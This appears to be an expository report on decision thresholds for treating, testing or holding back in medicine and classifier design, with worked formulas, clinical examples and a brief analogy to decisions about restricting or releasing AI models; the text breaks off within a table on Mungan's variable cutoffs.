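# Treatment, test and abstention thresholds: when to act, when to test further and when to hold back, in medicine, in classifiers and in the release of AI systems

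## The decision problem and the terms it uses

Threshold analysis is the part of decision theory that deals with choices between acting, holding back and finding out more. In the standard case, from medicine, a doctor sees a patient who may have a disease, and can treat at once, send the patient home, or order a test and decide when the result comes back. Treating at once helps if the disease is there and does some harm if it isn't. Sending the patient home avoids that harm but leaves the disease untreated if it is there. Testing takes time and money, can harm the patient, and can give the wrong result. The thresholds are the probabilities of disease at which the best choice changes from one of these options to another.

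The developer of an AI system can face a similar choice. A newly trained model may be dangerous, for example because it could give real help to someone who wants to build a weapon. The developer can restrict the model (withhold it, or limit who may use it and for what), evaluate it further, or release it to everyone. Restricting corresponds to treatment, because it helps if the danger is real and has only drawbacks if it isn't. Releasing corresponds to sending the patient home. The parallel is loose in places, and the medical case comes first because doctors can often count the outcomes of their decisions.

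### History

The idea of a third choice besides yes and no came into statistics from factory inspection and weapons testing. In 1929 Dodge and Romig devised schemes in which an inspector drew a second sample from a batch of goods only if the first left its quality in doubt (Armitage, *Sequential Analysis*). During the Second World War a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained to W. Allen Wallis of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University that trials with a fixed number of firings were wasteful, since a seasoned officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds (QuantEcon, *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*). Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman took the problem to their colleague Abraham Wald. By Wallis's account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald expected nothing to come of it, but two days after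 their first meeting he telephoned to say that tests that could stop early existed and were more powerful than the old ones. Wald set out the theory in two 1945 papers, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* and *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*. After each observation, the investigator accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or takes another observation. In 1957 C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, applied Wald's decision theory to a machine for reading magnetic-ink characters on checks, and allowed the machine to give no answer when the signal was ambiguous, which engineers call the reject option. Chow's second paper, of 1970, derived the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Both papers are reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). In medicine, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave a formula in 1975 for the probability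 of disease above which treating is better than not treating. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) reported that clinical applications had mostly concerned how one person facing alternatives ought to choose. Pauker and Kassirer added testing to the formula in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gives one threshold below which the doctor should do nothing and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing.

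Doctors and engineers both arrived at three zones, but from different starting points. Pauker and Kassirer began with a treatment and a particular test, whose reliability and risks a doctor could look up, and asked when the result was worth having. Chow began with a machine that had already measured a character, and asked when it should classify the character and when it should reject it. A rejected character went back for another scan or on to a human inspector. The designer set the penalty for rejection beforehand, and the theory did not cover how often the inspector would be right. Chow required only that the penalty be larger for a misreading than for a rejection, and larger for a rejection than for a correct reading. A developer who sends a model for further evaluation would like to know how reliable that evaluation is, as a doctor could with Pauker and Kassirer's test, but may have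 only a penalty for deferring the decision, as in Chow's theory.

### Probability, benefit, harm and cost

In this report, p is the decision-maker's probability that the condition is present, for example that the patient has the disease or that the model is dangerous. It depends on what the decision-maker knows, so two doctors with different information about the same patient can reasonably assign different values to p. Some values have good evidence behind them. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter in a National Academies volume on diagnostic technology, reports that over 90% of men whose chest pain is typical of angina and closely tied to exertion have coronary artery disease. The figure is about two-thirds when the pain follows exertion less predictably.

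The doctor often lacks such solid evidence. Published studies tend to report how common a symptom is among people with a disease, but the doctor needs to know how common the disease is among people with the symptom. Estimating from memory of similar patients is, in the chapter's words, "largely guesswork". An AI developer has even less to go on, because there are hardly any records of past models that someone later classified as dangerous or safe.

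B, the benefit of acting, is what the decision-maker gains by acting rather than not acting when the condition is present. H, the harm of acting, is what the decision-maker loses by acting rather than not acting when the condition is absent. For example, a patient with pneumonia who gets antibiotics may still have a miserable month, and B is how much worse the month would have been without them. Side effects in patients who have the disease are already subtracted from B, so H covers only patients without it. For the developer, B is the damage that a restriction prevents when the model is dangerous, and H is what users and the company lose when a harmless model is restricted.

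T is the total burden of the test itself in injury, money and delay. It excludes harm from a wrong result, which the calculation already includes through the test's error rates, so adding it to T would count it twice.

B, H and T have to be in the same unit, such as dollars, life expectancy, or a measure of how much the patient minds each outcome. The clinical and classifier sections all use B = 9, H = 1 and T = 0.05. If the unit is a month of healthy life, treatment gives a sick patient nine months and takes one month from a healthy patient, and the test takes about a day and a half from either. Only the ratios affect the decision, so the same numbers would work for weeks or thousands of dollars.

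### Sensitivity, specificity and Bayes's theorem

A test's sensitivity (Se) is the share of cases with the condition that test positive, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of cases without the condition that test negative. The example test has Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8, so it misses one sick patient in ten and gives a false alarm for one healthy patient in five.

Researchers estimate both figures by giving the test to people whose true state they can establish some other way, and the estimates depend on whom they choose. Sensitivity comes out too high if the sick group contains only advanced cases, and specificity comes out too high if the healthy group consists of fit volunteers. Estimates for the same test can therefore vary widely. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* tabulates thirteen studies of computed tomography for detecting whether lung cancer has spread within the chest, with sensitivity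 estimates from 0.29 to 0.95 and false-alarm rates from 0.02 to 0.54. Depending on which of these figures are right, a doctor could learn almost nothing from a scan or could nearly settle the question with it.

Whether a test result counts as positive also usually depends on a cutoff that someone has chosen. An exercise electrocardiogram yields a measurement in millimeters, and a doctor who counts 1 mm as abnormal will catch more disease, and raise more false alarms, than one who requires 2.5 mm. The example keeps Se and Sp fixed, as Pauker and Kassirer's model does. This is a simplification, because a doctor would do better to move the cutoff as p changes. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this leads to too little testing.

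Sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true state and give the chance of a result. The doctor has the result and wants the chance of the true state. Bayes's theorem makes the conversion, and it is easiest to follow with whole people. Suppose p = 10% and take 1,000 such patients. A hundred have the disease, and the test flags 90 of them. Nine hundred do not, and the test flags 180 of those. That makes 270 positive results, of which 90 belong to sick patients, so the probability of disease after a positive result is 90/270, or 33%. The remaining 730 patients test negative, and ten of them are sick, so after a negative result the probability is 10/730, or 1.4%. In symbols:

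Probability after a positive result = p × Se / [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

Probability after a negative result = p × (1 − Se) / [p × (1 − Se) + (1 − p) × Sp]

After a positive result from a fairly good test, this patient is thus still twice as likely to be healthy as sick. Healthy people outnumber sick people nine to one before testing, so the fifth of healthy people who test positive outnumber the nine-tenths of sick people who do.

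A second form of the theorem, which uses odds, is quicker by hand. The odds that a claim is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after a test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result in the sick divided by its probability in the healthy. For a positive result the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2. For a negative result it is 0.1/0.8, or one-eighth, so the same odds become 1 to 72.

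The same result means different things for different patients, because the starting probability goes into the sum:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 90% | 98% | 53% |

At the ends of the table, a result the doctor expected barely changes the probability. An unexpected result changes it much more, but may still not change the decision. For the men with typical angina, who start with a 90% probability of coronary disease, an abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 98% and a normal one lowers it only to 76%. Most physicians would begin medical treatment at well below 76%, so neither result would change their decision. The chapter's rule is to order a test only when its result could change what happens to the patient.

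The theorem is arithmetic, so any error comes from the inputs. The calculation assumes that Se and Sp stay the same whatever p is, but a test may well be less sensitive to early disease, when there are few symptoms and p is low. In that case, the calculated probability of disease after a negative result is too low.

### Expected value

A decision-maker can combine probabilities and values by calculating the expected value of each choice, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* justifies this method on the grounds that no doctor can be right about every patient, so the sensible policy is the one that produces the most good outcomes over a working lifetime.

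The chapter's example is a man with chronic pancreatitis whose internists wanted an operation and whose surgeons did not. Five percent of patients die from the surgery, and about 60% get relief from pain. The man could expect to live 20 years either way, and said that 20 years in pain were worth 12 without it. Medical treatment is therefore worth 12 healthy years. For a patient who survives it, surgery is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8 healthy years. The chapter uses 16.8 as the value of surgery, but accounting for operative deaths reduces it to 0.95 × 16.8, or about 16. Surgery is still about four years better than medical treatment, and the surgeons agreed to operate after seeing the analysis.

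The long-run argument for expected value suits a doctor better than an AI developer, who makes only a handful of release decisions, any one of which could go badly enough that later successes would not make up for it. A developer can still use expected value to keep separate judgments about probability and harm consistent with one another, but the reason for using it is then consistency rather than a good average result.

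In the shared example, treating a patient gains 9 units with probability p and loses 1 unit with probability 1 − p, compared with not treating. Before any test, p is 10% and the average gain and loss are both 0.9, so treating and not treating are equally good. After a positive test, p is one-third, and treatment leaves the patient better off by an average of 2.33 units, a gain of 3 minus a loss of 0.67. After a negative test, the average gain is 0.12 and the average loss 0.99, so treatment would leave the patient worse off by an average of 0.86 units.

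## The treatment threshold when no test is available

Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 method is for a doctor who has done every appropriate test and still isn't sure of the diagnosis. The doctor can only treat or not treat, so a single probability of disease separates the two choices.

### Deriving the threshold

The patient is either sick or healthy, and the doctor either treats or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write U1 for the value of the outcome when a sick patient gets treatment, U2 when a healthy patient gets it, U3 when a sick patient goes without and U4 when a healthy patient goes without. Then:

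Expected value of treating = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Expected value of not treating = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × (U1 − U3) − (1 − p) × (U4 − U2). The difference U1 − U3 is the benefit B, and U4 − U2 is the harm H. Treating is therefore better when

pB > (1 − p)H

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > H − pH, and moving pH to the left gives p(B + H) > H. So the doctor should treat when

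p > H / (H + B)

If B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 10%. In terms of odds, treatment is better when p/(1 − p) exceeds H/B, which here is 1 to 9.

The formula contains only differences between outcomes, so the severity of the disease matters only as far as treatment changes it. A fatal disease that treatment barely affects has a higher threshold than a mild one with a harmless and effective remedy. The four values can also be costs. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a cost of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, 5 to an unneeded intervention and 0 to correctly leaving a healthy person alone. B is then 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, just under 6%.

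| B divided by H | Threshold | Patients treated per sick patient, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 |
| 19 | 5% | 20 |
| 99 | 1% | 100 |

Once B is several times H, doubling B roughly halves the threshold. If H is 1 and a doctor estimates B at 9 but could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the threshold is between about 5% and 18%. A patient whose probability of disease is 30% is above that whole range, so the doctor can decide to treat without a more precise estimate of B.

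### From a threshold back to values

Doctors often find it easier to name a threshold than to put numbers on B and H, and the formula can be used in reverse to calculate the ratio of B to H from the threshold. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Nine of the ten men have an unnecessary biopsy, so the urologist is treating one delayed diagnosis as nine times as bad as one unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 20% would make it four times as bad, and 5% nineteen times.

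Their urologist also gives reasons for keeping the biopsy threshold between 5% and 20%. About 5% of all 70-year-olds have high-grade disease, so a threshold below 5% would mean a biopsy for almost every 70-year-old, which is not what urologists do. Biopsy also causes infection in around 4% of men, and the urologist thinks the risk of cancer ought to be higher than that. The urologist can't imagine many men refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%.

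Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, start from the patient's probability, p. They attribute the slow adoption of Pauker and Kassirer's method to the fact that it requires the doctor to quantify every harm and expense in advance. They propose working out (1 − p)/p, the ratio of B to H at which the two choices are equally good. In their example, a healthy woman of 35 has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and has about a 6% chance of developing them. The ratio is 0.94/0.06, or about 16, so antibiotics are worth giving only if failing to treat would be at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. It is easier to judge whether the actual ratio exceeds 16 than to estimate it. But the doctor still has to weigh the woman's health, antibiotic resistance and money against one another, since they may favour different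 choices.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin used the same exchange rate to compare prediction rules in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Suppose a study applies some rule for choosing whom to treat to N patients. Compared with treating nobody, the rule gains B for every true positive (a sick patient it selects) and loses H for every false positive (a healthy patient it selects). Dividing the total by N and by B expresses it in true positives per patient. Since H/B equals the odds at the threshold probability, written pt, nobody needs to know B and H separately:

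Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × pt / (1 − pt)

Vickers and colleagues' 2016 paper has a small example. A hundred men have raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein that can be a sign of cancer, and 25 of them have high-grade cancer. Current practice is to biopsy all of them. A new blood marker is high in 72 men, of whom 22 have the cancer and 50 don't. At a threshold of 10%, each unnecessary biopsy counts as one-ninth of a cancer found. Biopsying everyone scores 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 per hundred men, and biopsying only those with a high marker scores 22 − 50/9 = 16.4. The marker makes things slightly worse. The same sum at other thresholds gives:

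| Threshold | Biopsy all 100 men | Biopsy the 72 with a high marker | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 16.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 9.5 | 0 |

A score of 9.5 is as good as finding nine and a half cancers per hundred men without a single unnecessary biopsy.

The marker misses three cancers and spares 25 men a biopsy, so it is worth using only for someone who would accept missing one cancer to avoid about eight unnecessary biopsies. That corresponds to a threshold of 3/28, or 10.7%, which is also the probability of cancer in a man whose marker is low. At thresholds above 22/72, or 31%, which is the probability of cancer in a man whose marker is high, the best policy is to biopsy nobody. The marker's result changes what a urologist would do only at thresholds between 10.7% and 31%.

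Many prediction models give each patient a probability instead of a yes or no. The threshold then determines both which patients count as positive and how much weight false positives get. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. The best strategy at a given threshold is the one with the highest curve, and a model is most useful if its curve is highest across the whole range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues take that range to be 5% to 20%, based on the urologist's reasoning.

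The marker finds 88% of cancers and correctly clears 33% of the men without cancer, but it is hard to tell from those two figures whether anyone should use it. The area under the curve, a common measure of a model's accuracy, has a similar weakness. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every prediction by ten. The ranking and the area under the curve would stay the same, but net benefit would fall, because a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy.

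The method has spread widely. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports that a PubMed search for the method's name returned more than 3,400 results for 2022 alone. Results from the method still depend on the data. Three missed cancers are so few that the 10.7% figure could easily have been 7% or 14% in another hundred men, and the curves would cross at a different point in a clinic where fewer men have cancer. In their guide, Vickers and colleagues defend choosing the strategy with the highest expected value whether or not the difference is statistically significant, much as a person hurrying home would take the bus route that has been faster on average. They use confidence intervals mainly to decide whether to do more research. Their approach is reasonable if someone has to choose now, but less so if it is possible to wait for a larger study.

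### When treatment can fail

In the derivation, every sick patient gets the same benefit from treatment. In practice, treatment works for only some patients, and a failed operation can leave a patient worse off than no operation. Suppose treatment succeeds in a share s of sick patients, who gain B, and leaves the rest worse off by F. The average benefit to a sick patient is then sB − (1 − s)F, which replaces B in the formula. With B = 9, H = 1 and F = 1, a treatment that works 60% of the time has an average benefit of 5 and a threshold of 17% instead of 10%. If it works only 20% of the time, the average benefit is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

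The health economists Felder and Mayrhofer (2022), in *Treatment Decisions*, combine the risk of a wrong diagnosis with the risk that treatment fails. Allowing for failure raises the threshold, which might explain why some doctors seem to wait for much higher probabilities than Pauker and Kassirer's formula recommends. However, if a doctor takes B, the benefit of treatment, from a clinical trial, it is already an average over successes and failures, and correcting it would count the failures twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that, for a decision-maker who maximizes expected utility, the model gives identical results however the treatment effect is represented. So the correction matters for a doctor who estimated B by imagining a successful treatment.

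The two risks do differ for people who dislike risk. Take a patient with a year ahead, who can expect 12 good months if healthy and untreated, 11 if healthy and treated, 10 if sick and treated, and 1 if sick and untreated. Counted in months, B is 9, H is 1 and the threshold is 10%. Now suppose that each extra month is worth less than the one before, with a year valued at the square root of its good months. B becomes 2.16, H becomes 0.15 and the threshold falls to about 6%. Treatment works like insurance here, because it protects the patient from the worst outcome while making the best one only slightly worse. When the diagnosis is certain and the operation is the gamble, a patient who dislikes risk requires a higher chance of success. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, find a similar difference among people who dislike not knowing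 the probabilities, who lean toward treatment when the probability of disease is in doubt and away from it when the probability of success is.

### When the outcome is part of the disease

The formula also assumes that p and the values of the outcomes are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this assumption fails whenever doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. Their example is venous thromboembolism, blood clots in the deep veins or the lungs. After a first clot, patients take anticoagulant drugs for at least three months. The doctor then has to decide whether to continue the drugs, which prevent further clots but cause bleeding.

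In a trial of one such drug, rivaroxaban, 42 of 594 patients on placebo had another clot (7.1%), against 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3%). The drug thus cut the risk by 81%. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%, and begin by assuming that a bleed is as bad as a clot. Treatment is then worthwhile when

p × M × RRR > Hrx

where M is the risk of another clot without treatment, RRR is the proportion of that risk the drug removes, and Hrx is the added risk of bleeding. Solving for p gives 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), or 83%. This is H/(H + B) again. The drug prevents 5.8 clots per hundred patients and causes 4.8 bleeds, so the net benefit to a patient with the disease is only 1.0, and 4.8/(4.8 + 1.0) is 83%.

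Guidelines don't ask doctors to be 83% sure of anything before continuing the drug. Djulbegovic and colleagues trace the problem to the definition of the disease. If "disease" means recurrence, which doctors diagnose by finding a new clot, the risk of a new clot enters the calculation twice, as p and as M. Their paper instead defines the disease as the tendency to form clots that the first clot revealed. Every patient in the trial had that tendency, so p is 1, and solving for M gives a threshold of Hrx/RRR, or 5.9%. Patients whose risk of another clot is above 5.9% should continue the drug, and the risk in the trial's placebo group was 7.1%. The 2019 guide to decision curves applies the same rule to a drug that prevents heart attacks and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The threshold is 10% if the drug removes a tenth of the risk of a heart attack and 5% if it removes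 a fifth.

The repair is correct, but it changes less than it seems to. Both thresholds come from the same inequality, and both favor continuing treatment for the trial's patients, whose p was 100% and whose risk of recurrence, M, was 7.1%. The error is to compare that risk with the 83% threshold, which applies to the diagnosis. Djulbegovic and colleagues also suggest that the outcome threshold, which can never be higher than the diagnostic one, may help explain why doctors depart from the original model. But the two thresholds apply to different probabilities, so a lower outcome threshold doesn't show that doctors treat too readily or too reluctantly.

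### Whose values count

B and H are value judgments, and patients may disagree with their doctors about them. A patient who agrees about the benefit but gives the side effects twice the weight has a threshold of 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, compared with the doctor's 10%. At a 14% probability of disease, the doctor would treat and the patient would rather not.

Djulbegovic and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the harm by the weight the patient gives it. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold for continuing rivaroxaban from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, so their threshold is 0.3%. They conclude that the range from 0.3% to 5.9% includes the levels that guidelines use, but it includes only the lowest of them. The guidelines class a recurrence risk of 3% as low, 15% as intermediate and above 30% as high. Those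 risks also cover five years, while the trial lasted 6 to 12 months.

Decision curves show the result for every plausible threshold, so researchers don't have to ask each patient about his values. A man with young children who fears missing a cancer might have a threshold of 5%, and an older man who dislikes medical procedures might have one of 15%. The marker in the prostate example is worse than biopsying everyone for the younger man and better for the older one. A urologist considering the marker for a particular patient still has to find out whether that man's threshold is above or below 10.7%.

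## The two thresholds that bound testing

When a doctor can also order a test, two thresholds replace the single treatment threshold of 10%, one below it and one above it. Pauker and Kassirer derived both in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

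### Deriving the thresholds

It is simplest to measure each option against sending the patient home, which then has a value of zero. Treating at once is worth pB − (1 − p)H, as before. A doctor who tests will treat everyone with a positive result and nobody with a negative one. Sick patients who test positive gain B, and they make up p × Se of all patients. Healthy patients who test positive lose H, and they make up (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). Everyone loses T. So:

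Value of testing = p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − T

At the testing threshold this equals zero, because testing is exactly as good as sending the patient home. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B] = (1 − Sp) × H + T, and therefore:

Testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

At the test-treatment threshold, testing is exactly as good as treating at once. Setting the two values equal and canceling what they share leaves:

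(1 − p) × Sp × H − T = p × (1 − Se) × B

The left side is the harm that the test spares healthy patients by clearing them, minus what the test costs. The right side is the benefit that sick patients lose when the test misses them. Solving for p gives:

Test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

With B = 9, H = 1, T = 0.05, Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8, the testing threshold is 0.25/8.3, or 3.0%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.75/1.7, or 44.1%.

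Counting patients confirms the upper threshold. Among 1,000 patients with a 44% probability of disease, 440 are sick and 560 are healthy. Compared with treating all of them, testing spares 448 healthy people a needless treatment, a gain of one unit each. It also misses 44 sick people, who lose nine units each, or 396 in all. The net gain is 52 units before subtracting 50 for the tests themselves, so testing and treating everyone are almost equal in value.

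On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line. The line for sending the patient home is flat at zero. The line for treating at once climbs from −1, when the patient is certainly healthy, to 9, when the patient is certainly sick. The line for testing starts higher, at −0.25, and ends lower, at 8.05. The best choice at any p is the option with the highest line, which is testing when p is between 3.0% and 44.1%.

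Half of this calculation is much older than clinical decision analysis. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace the expression p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H to Charles Peirce, who used it in 1884 to calculate the average profit from tornado forecasts. Peirce considered only places where a tornado was unlikely and people would take no precautions without a forecast. The test-treatment threshold concerns the opposite case, in which people would take precautions without a forecast, and a forecast is useful because it lets them skip precautions when no tornado is expected.

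### Results that cannot change the decision

Suppose the patient's probability of disease is 2%. A positive result raises it to only 8.4%, still below the 10% at which treatment becomes worthwhile, and a negative result lowers it. The doctor would send the patient home in either case, so the test doesn't help the decision, even if it is free. A doctor who tested 1,000 such patients and treated the positives anyway would help 18 sick people, a gain of 162 units, and needlessly treat 196 healthy ones, a loss of 196 units.

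When the probability of disease is high, a negative result doesn't change the decision to treat. A patient who starts at 50% still has an 11% probability of disease after a negative test, which is high enough for the doctor to treat.

The odds form of Bayes's theorem, worked backward, gives the probabilities at which a test result starts to matter. The doctor wants the probability after a positive result to reach 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing those odds by the likelihood ratio of a positive result, 4.5, gives the starting odds needed, 1 to 40.5, or 2.4%. Dividing instead by the likelihood ratio of a negative result, one-eighth, gives 8 to 9, or 47%. Setting T to zero in the two formulas produces the same figures. For tuberculosis, where the last available test is often inaccurate, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* recommends viewing the treatment threshold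 as split in two by the likelihood ratios.

A test may not be worth doing even if its result could change the decision. For a patient with a 2.7% probability of disease, a positive result would raise the probability to 11%, so the doctor would treat. But the expected gain from testing this patient is only 0.024 units, less than the 0.05 units lost by doing the test. The same is true for probabilities between 44.1% and 47%.

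### What the cost of the test does

UCSF's textbook chapter *Dichotomous tests* (2018) uses influenza to separate the effect of a test's errors from that of its cost. An antiviral drug shortens flu by about a day. The chapter values that day at $160 and the drug costs $60, so B is $100, H is $60 and the treatment threshold is 37.5%. A rapid bedside test costs $10 and has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%.

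| Flu test | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors, free | 4% | 70% |
| Never wrong, costs $10 | 10% | 83% |
| Makes errors, costs $10 | 17% | 57% |

For a test that is never wrong, the formulas simplify to T/B and 1 − T/H. At a 10% probability of flu, a doctor has to test ten patients on average, at a total cost of $100, to find one who will gain $100 from the drug.

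The study that supplied the chapter's data found influenza in 18 of 233 children hospitalized with fever or respiratory symptoms, or 7.7%. With the chapter's accuracy figures, a positive result would raise a child's probability to 56%, well above the treatment threshold, so the test could change what the doctor does, but it still isn't worth its $10 cost. Testing 1,000 such children would bring about $5,800 in benefit to the 58 it correctly flagged and waste about $2,800 on drugs for 46 who didn't have influenza. The net benefit of $3,000 is less than a third of the $10,000 that the tests would cost. At these prices the doctor should neither test nor treat, though this conclusion depends on valuing the drug at one day's relief. A doctor who thought that it also prevented serious complications would use a much larger B.

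UCSF's chapter suggests two questions for finding out which factor limits testing. The first is whether a doctor would do the test if it were perfect. If not, the reason is its cost or risk. Doctors don't perform lumbar punctures on feverish babies who look well, because too few would have meningitis to justify the procedure. The second question is whether a doctor would do the test if it were free and painless. If not, the reason is its errors, as with mammograms for 30-year-old women, where false alarms would far outnumber cancers.

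In the shared example, a rise in T moves the two thresholds at very different speeds:

| T | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.0% | 44.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 35.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.2% | 23.5% |
| 0.63 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Each additional tenth of a unit of cost or risk from the test raises the lower threshold by 1.2 percentage points and lowers the upper one by 5.9. A patient with a low probability of disease stands to gain nine units if the test finds it, so a small increase in that probability makes up for the test's added cost or risk. For a patient with a high probability, the test can help only by avoiding the one-unit loss from treatment, and it may also miss the disease. A doctor's uncertainty about a test's cost or risk therefore most affects the care of patients who would otherwise be treated straight away.

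### When the middle zone disappears

In the last row of the table, the two thresholds meet at 10%, the treatment threshold. Böttcher and Felder show why. Below the treatment threshold, the alternative to testing is sending the patient home, and the advantage of testing grows as p rises because the test finds more sick patients. Above it, the alternative is treating at once, and the advantage shrinks as p rises because the test spares fewer healthy patients from treatment. The advantage therefore peaks at the treatment threshold, so a test that isn't worth doing there isn't worth doing at any p.

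To find the size of the peak, put p = H/(B + H) into the value of testing. Then 1 − p is B/(B + H), and the expression becomes:

Value of testing at the treatment threshold = (Se + Sp − 1) × BH/(B + H) − T

So a middle zone exists only if:

T < (Se + Sp − 1) × BH/(B + H)

In the shared example, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. If the unit is a month of healthy life, the test is useful for some patients as long as it takes away less than about 19 days of healthy life. For the flu test, the limit is $26.25.

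Youden's index, Se + Sp − 1, measures how much more often a test is positive in sick people than in healthy people. It is 0 for a test whose result doesn't depend on the patient's condition and 1 for a perfect test. A test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 5% has an index of 0, because it is positive in 95% of both sick and healthy people.

The other factor, BH/(B + H), is always smaller than both B and H. So no test is worth doing if T is as large as H, the harm of the needless treatment it might prevent. If the treatment were a drug so mild that H was 0.05, the same as T, the doctor should never test, however much the drug helped the sick. With B unchanged, the treatment threshold would be 0.6%, and the doctor should treat everyone above it.

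The formulas still produce two thresholds when there is no testing zone. With T = 0.7, the testing threshold is 10.8% and the test-treatment threshold is 5.9%, so a doctor who followed both literally would have to both treat and not treat a patient with an 8% probability of disease. Because the thresholds have crossed, the doctor should use the single treatment threshold of 10% instead.

### The same test for people with different values

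The calculations so far fix B and H and find which patients should have the test. Böttcher and Felder also solve the equations the other way, fixing the patient's probability and finding which values of B and H justify testing. Decision curves address the same question. For a patient at 10% and a test that carries no burden, testing is justified at any treatment threshold between 1.4% and 33%, the probabilities of disease after a negative and a positive result. With B still at 9, a test burden of 0.05 narrows the range to between 2.1% and 32%.

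This is a wide range. One person might regard missing the disease as 45 times as bad as a needless treatment, and another only about twice as bad, and both should want the test. If no test were available, the first would treat a patient with a 10% chance of disease and the second wouldn't. A test that separates patients fairly well therefore makes some disputes over values unimportant. But the dispute remains for patients near the ends of the middle zone, whom one person would test and the other would treat or send home.

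### Mungan's criticism

Both formulas keep the cutoff fixed, even for a graded test, which gives a number instead of a yes or no. Mungan finds that a fixed cutoff undervalues such a test, so the testing threshold comes out too high, the test-treatment threshold too low, or both. This makes the middle zone too narrow, which Mungan calls the undertesting bias.

The cutoff should move with p because p changes the relative importance of the two kinds of error. If the disease is unlikely, nearly everyone who takes the test is healthy and there are many false alarms, so the doctor should treat only after a very abnormal result. If the disease is likely, the main danger is wrongly reassuring a sick patient, so the doctor should withhold treatment only after a very normal result. The cutoff should be the score that would leave the patient's probability of disease exactly at the treatment threshold.

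Suppose the scores on a blood test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both healthy and sick people, and average 0 in healthy people and 2 in sick people. A fixed cutoff at 1 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84.1%. With B = 9, H = 1 and T = 0.05, the two formulas give a testing threshold of 2.7% and a test-treatment threshold of 34.9%.

Now let the cutoff vary. The likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the sick group's curve at x divided by the height of the healthy group's, which works out to e^(2x − 2). The doctor is indifferent about treatment when the patient's odds of disease times this ratio equal H/B. Solving for x gives:

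Best cutoff = 1 + ½ × ln[(1 − p)H / (pB)]

The best cutoff is the midpoint only at p = 10%, the treatment threshold, where the logarithm is zero. The last two columns of this table give the gain from testing over the better of treating and not treating, after subtracting T.

| p | Best cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Gain with best cutoff | Gain with cutoff at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.85 | 56% | 97% | 0.02 | −0.05 |
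| 10% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 95% | 63% | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 98% | 46% | 0.10 | −0.34 |

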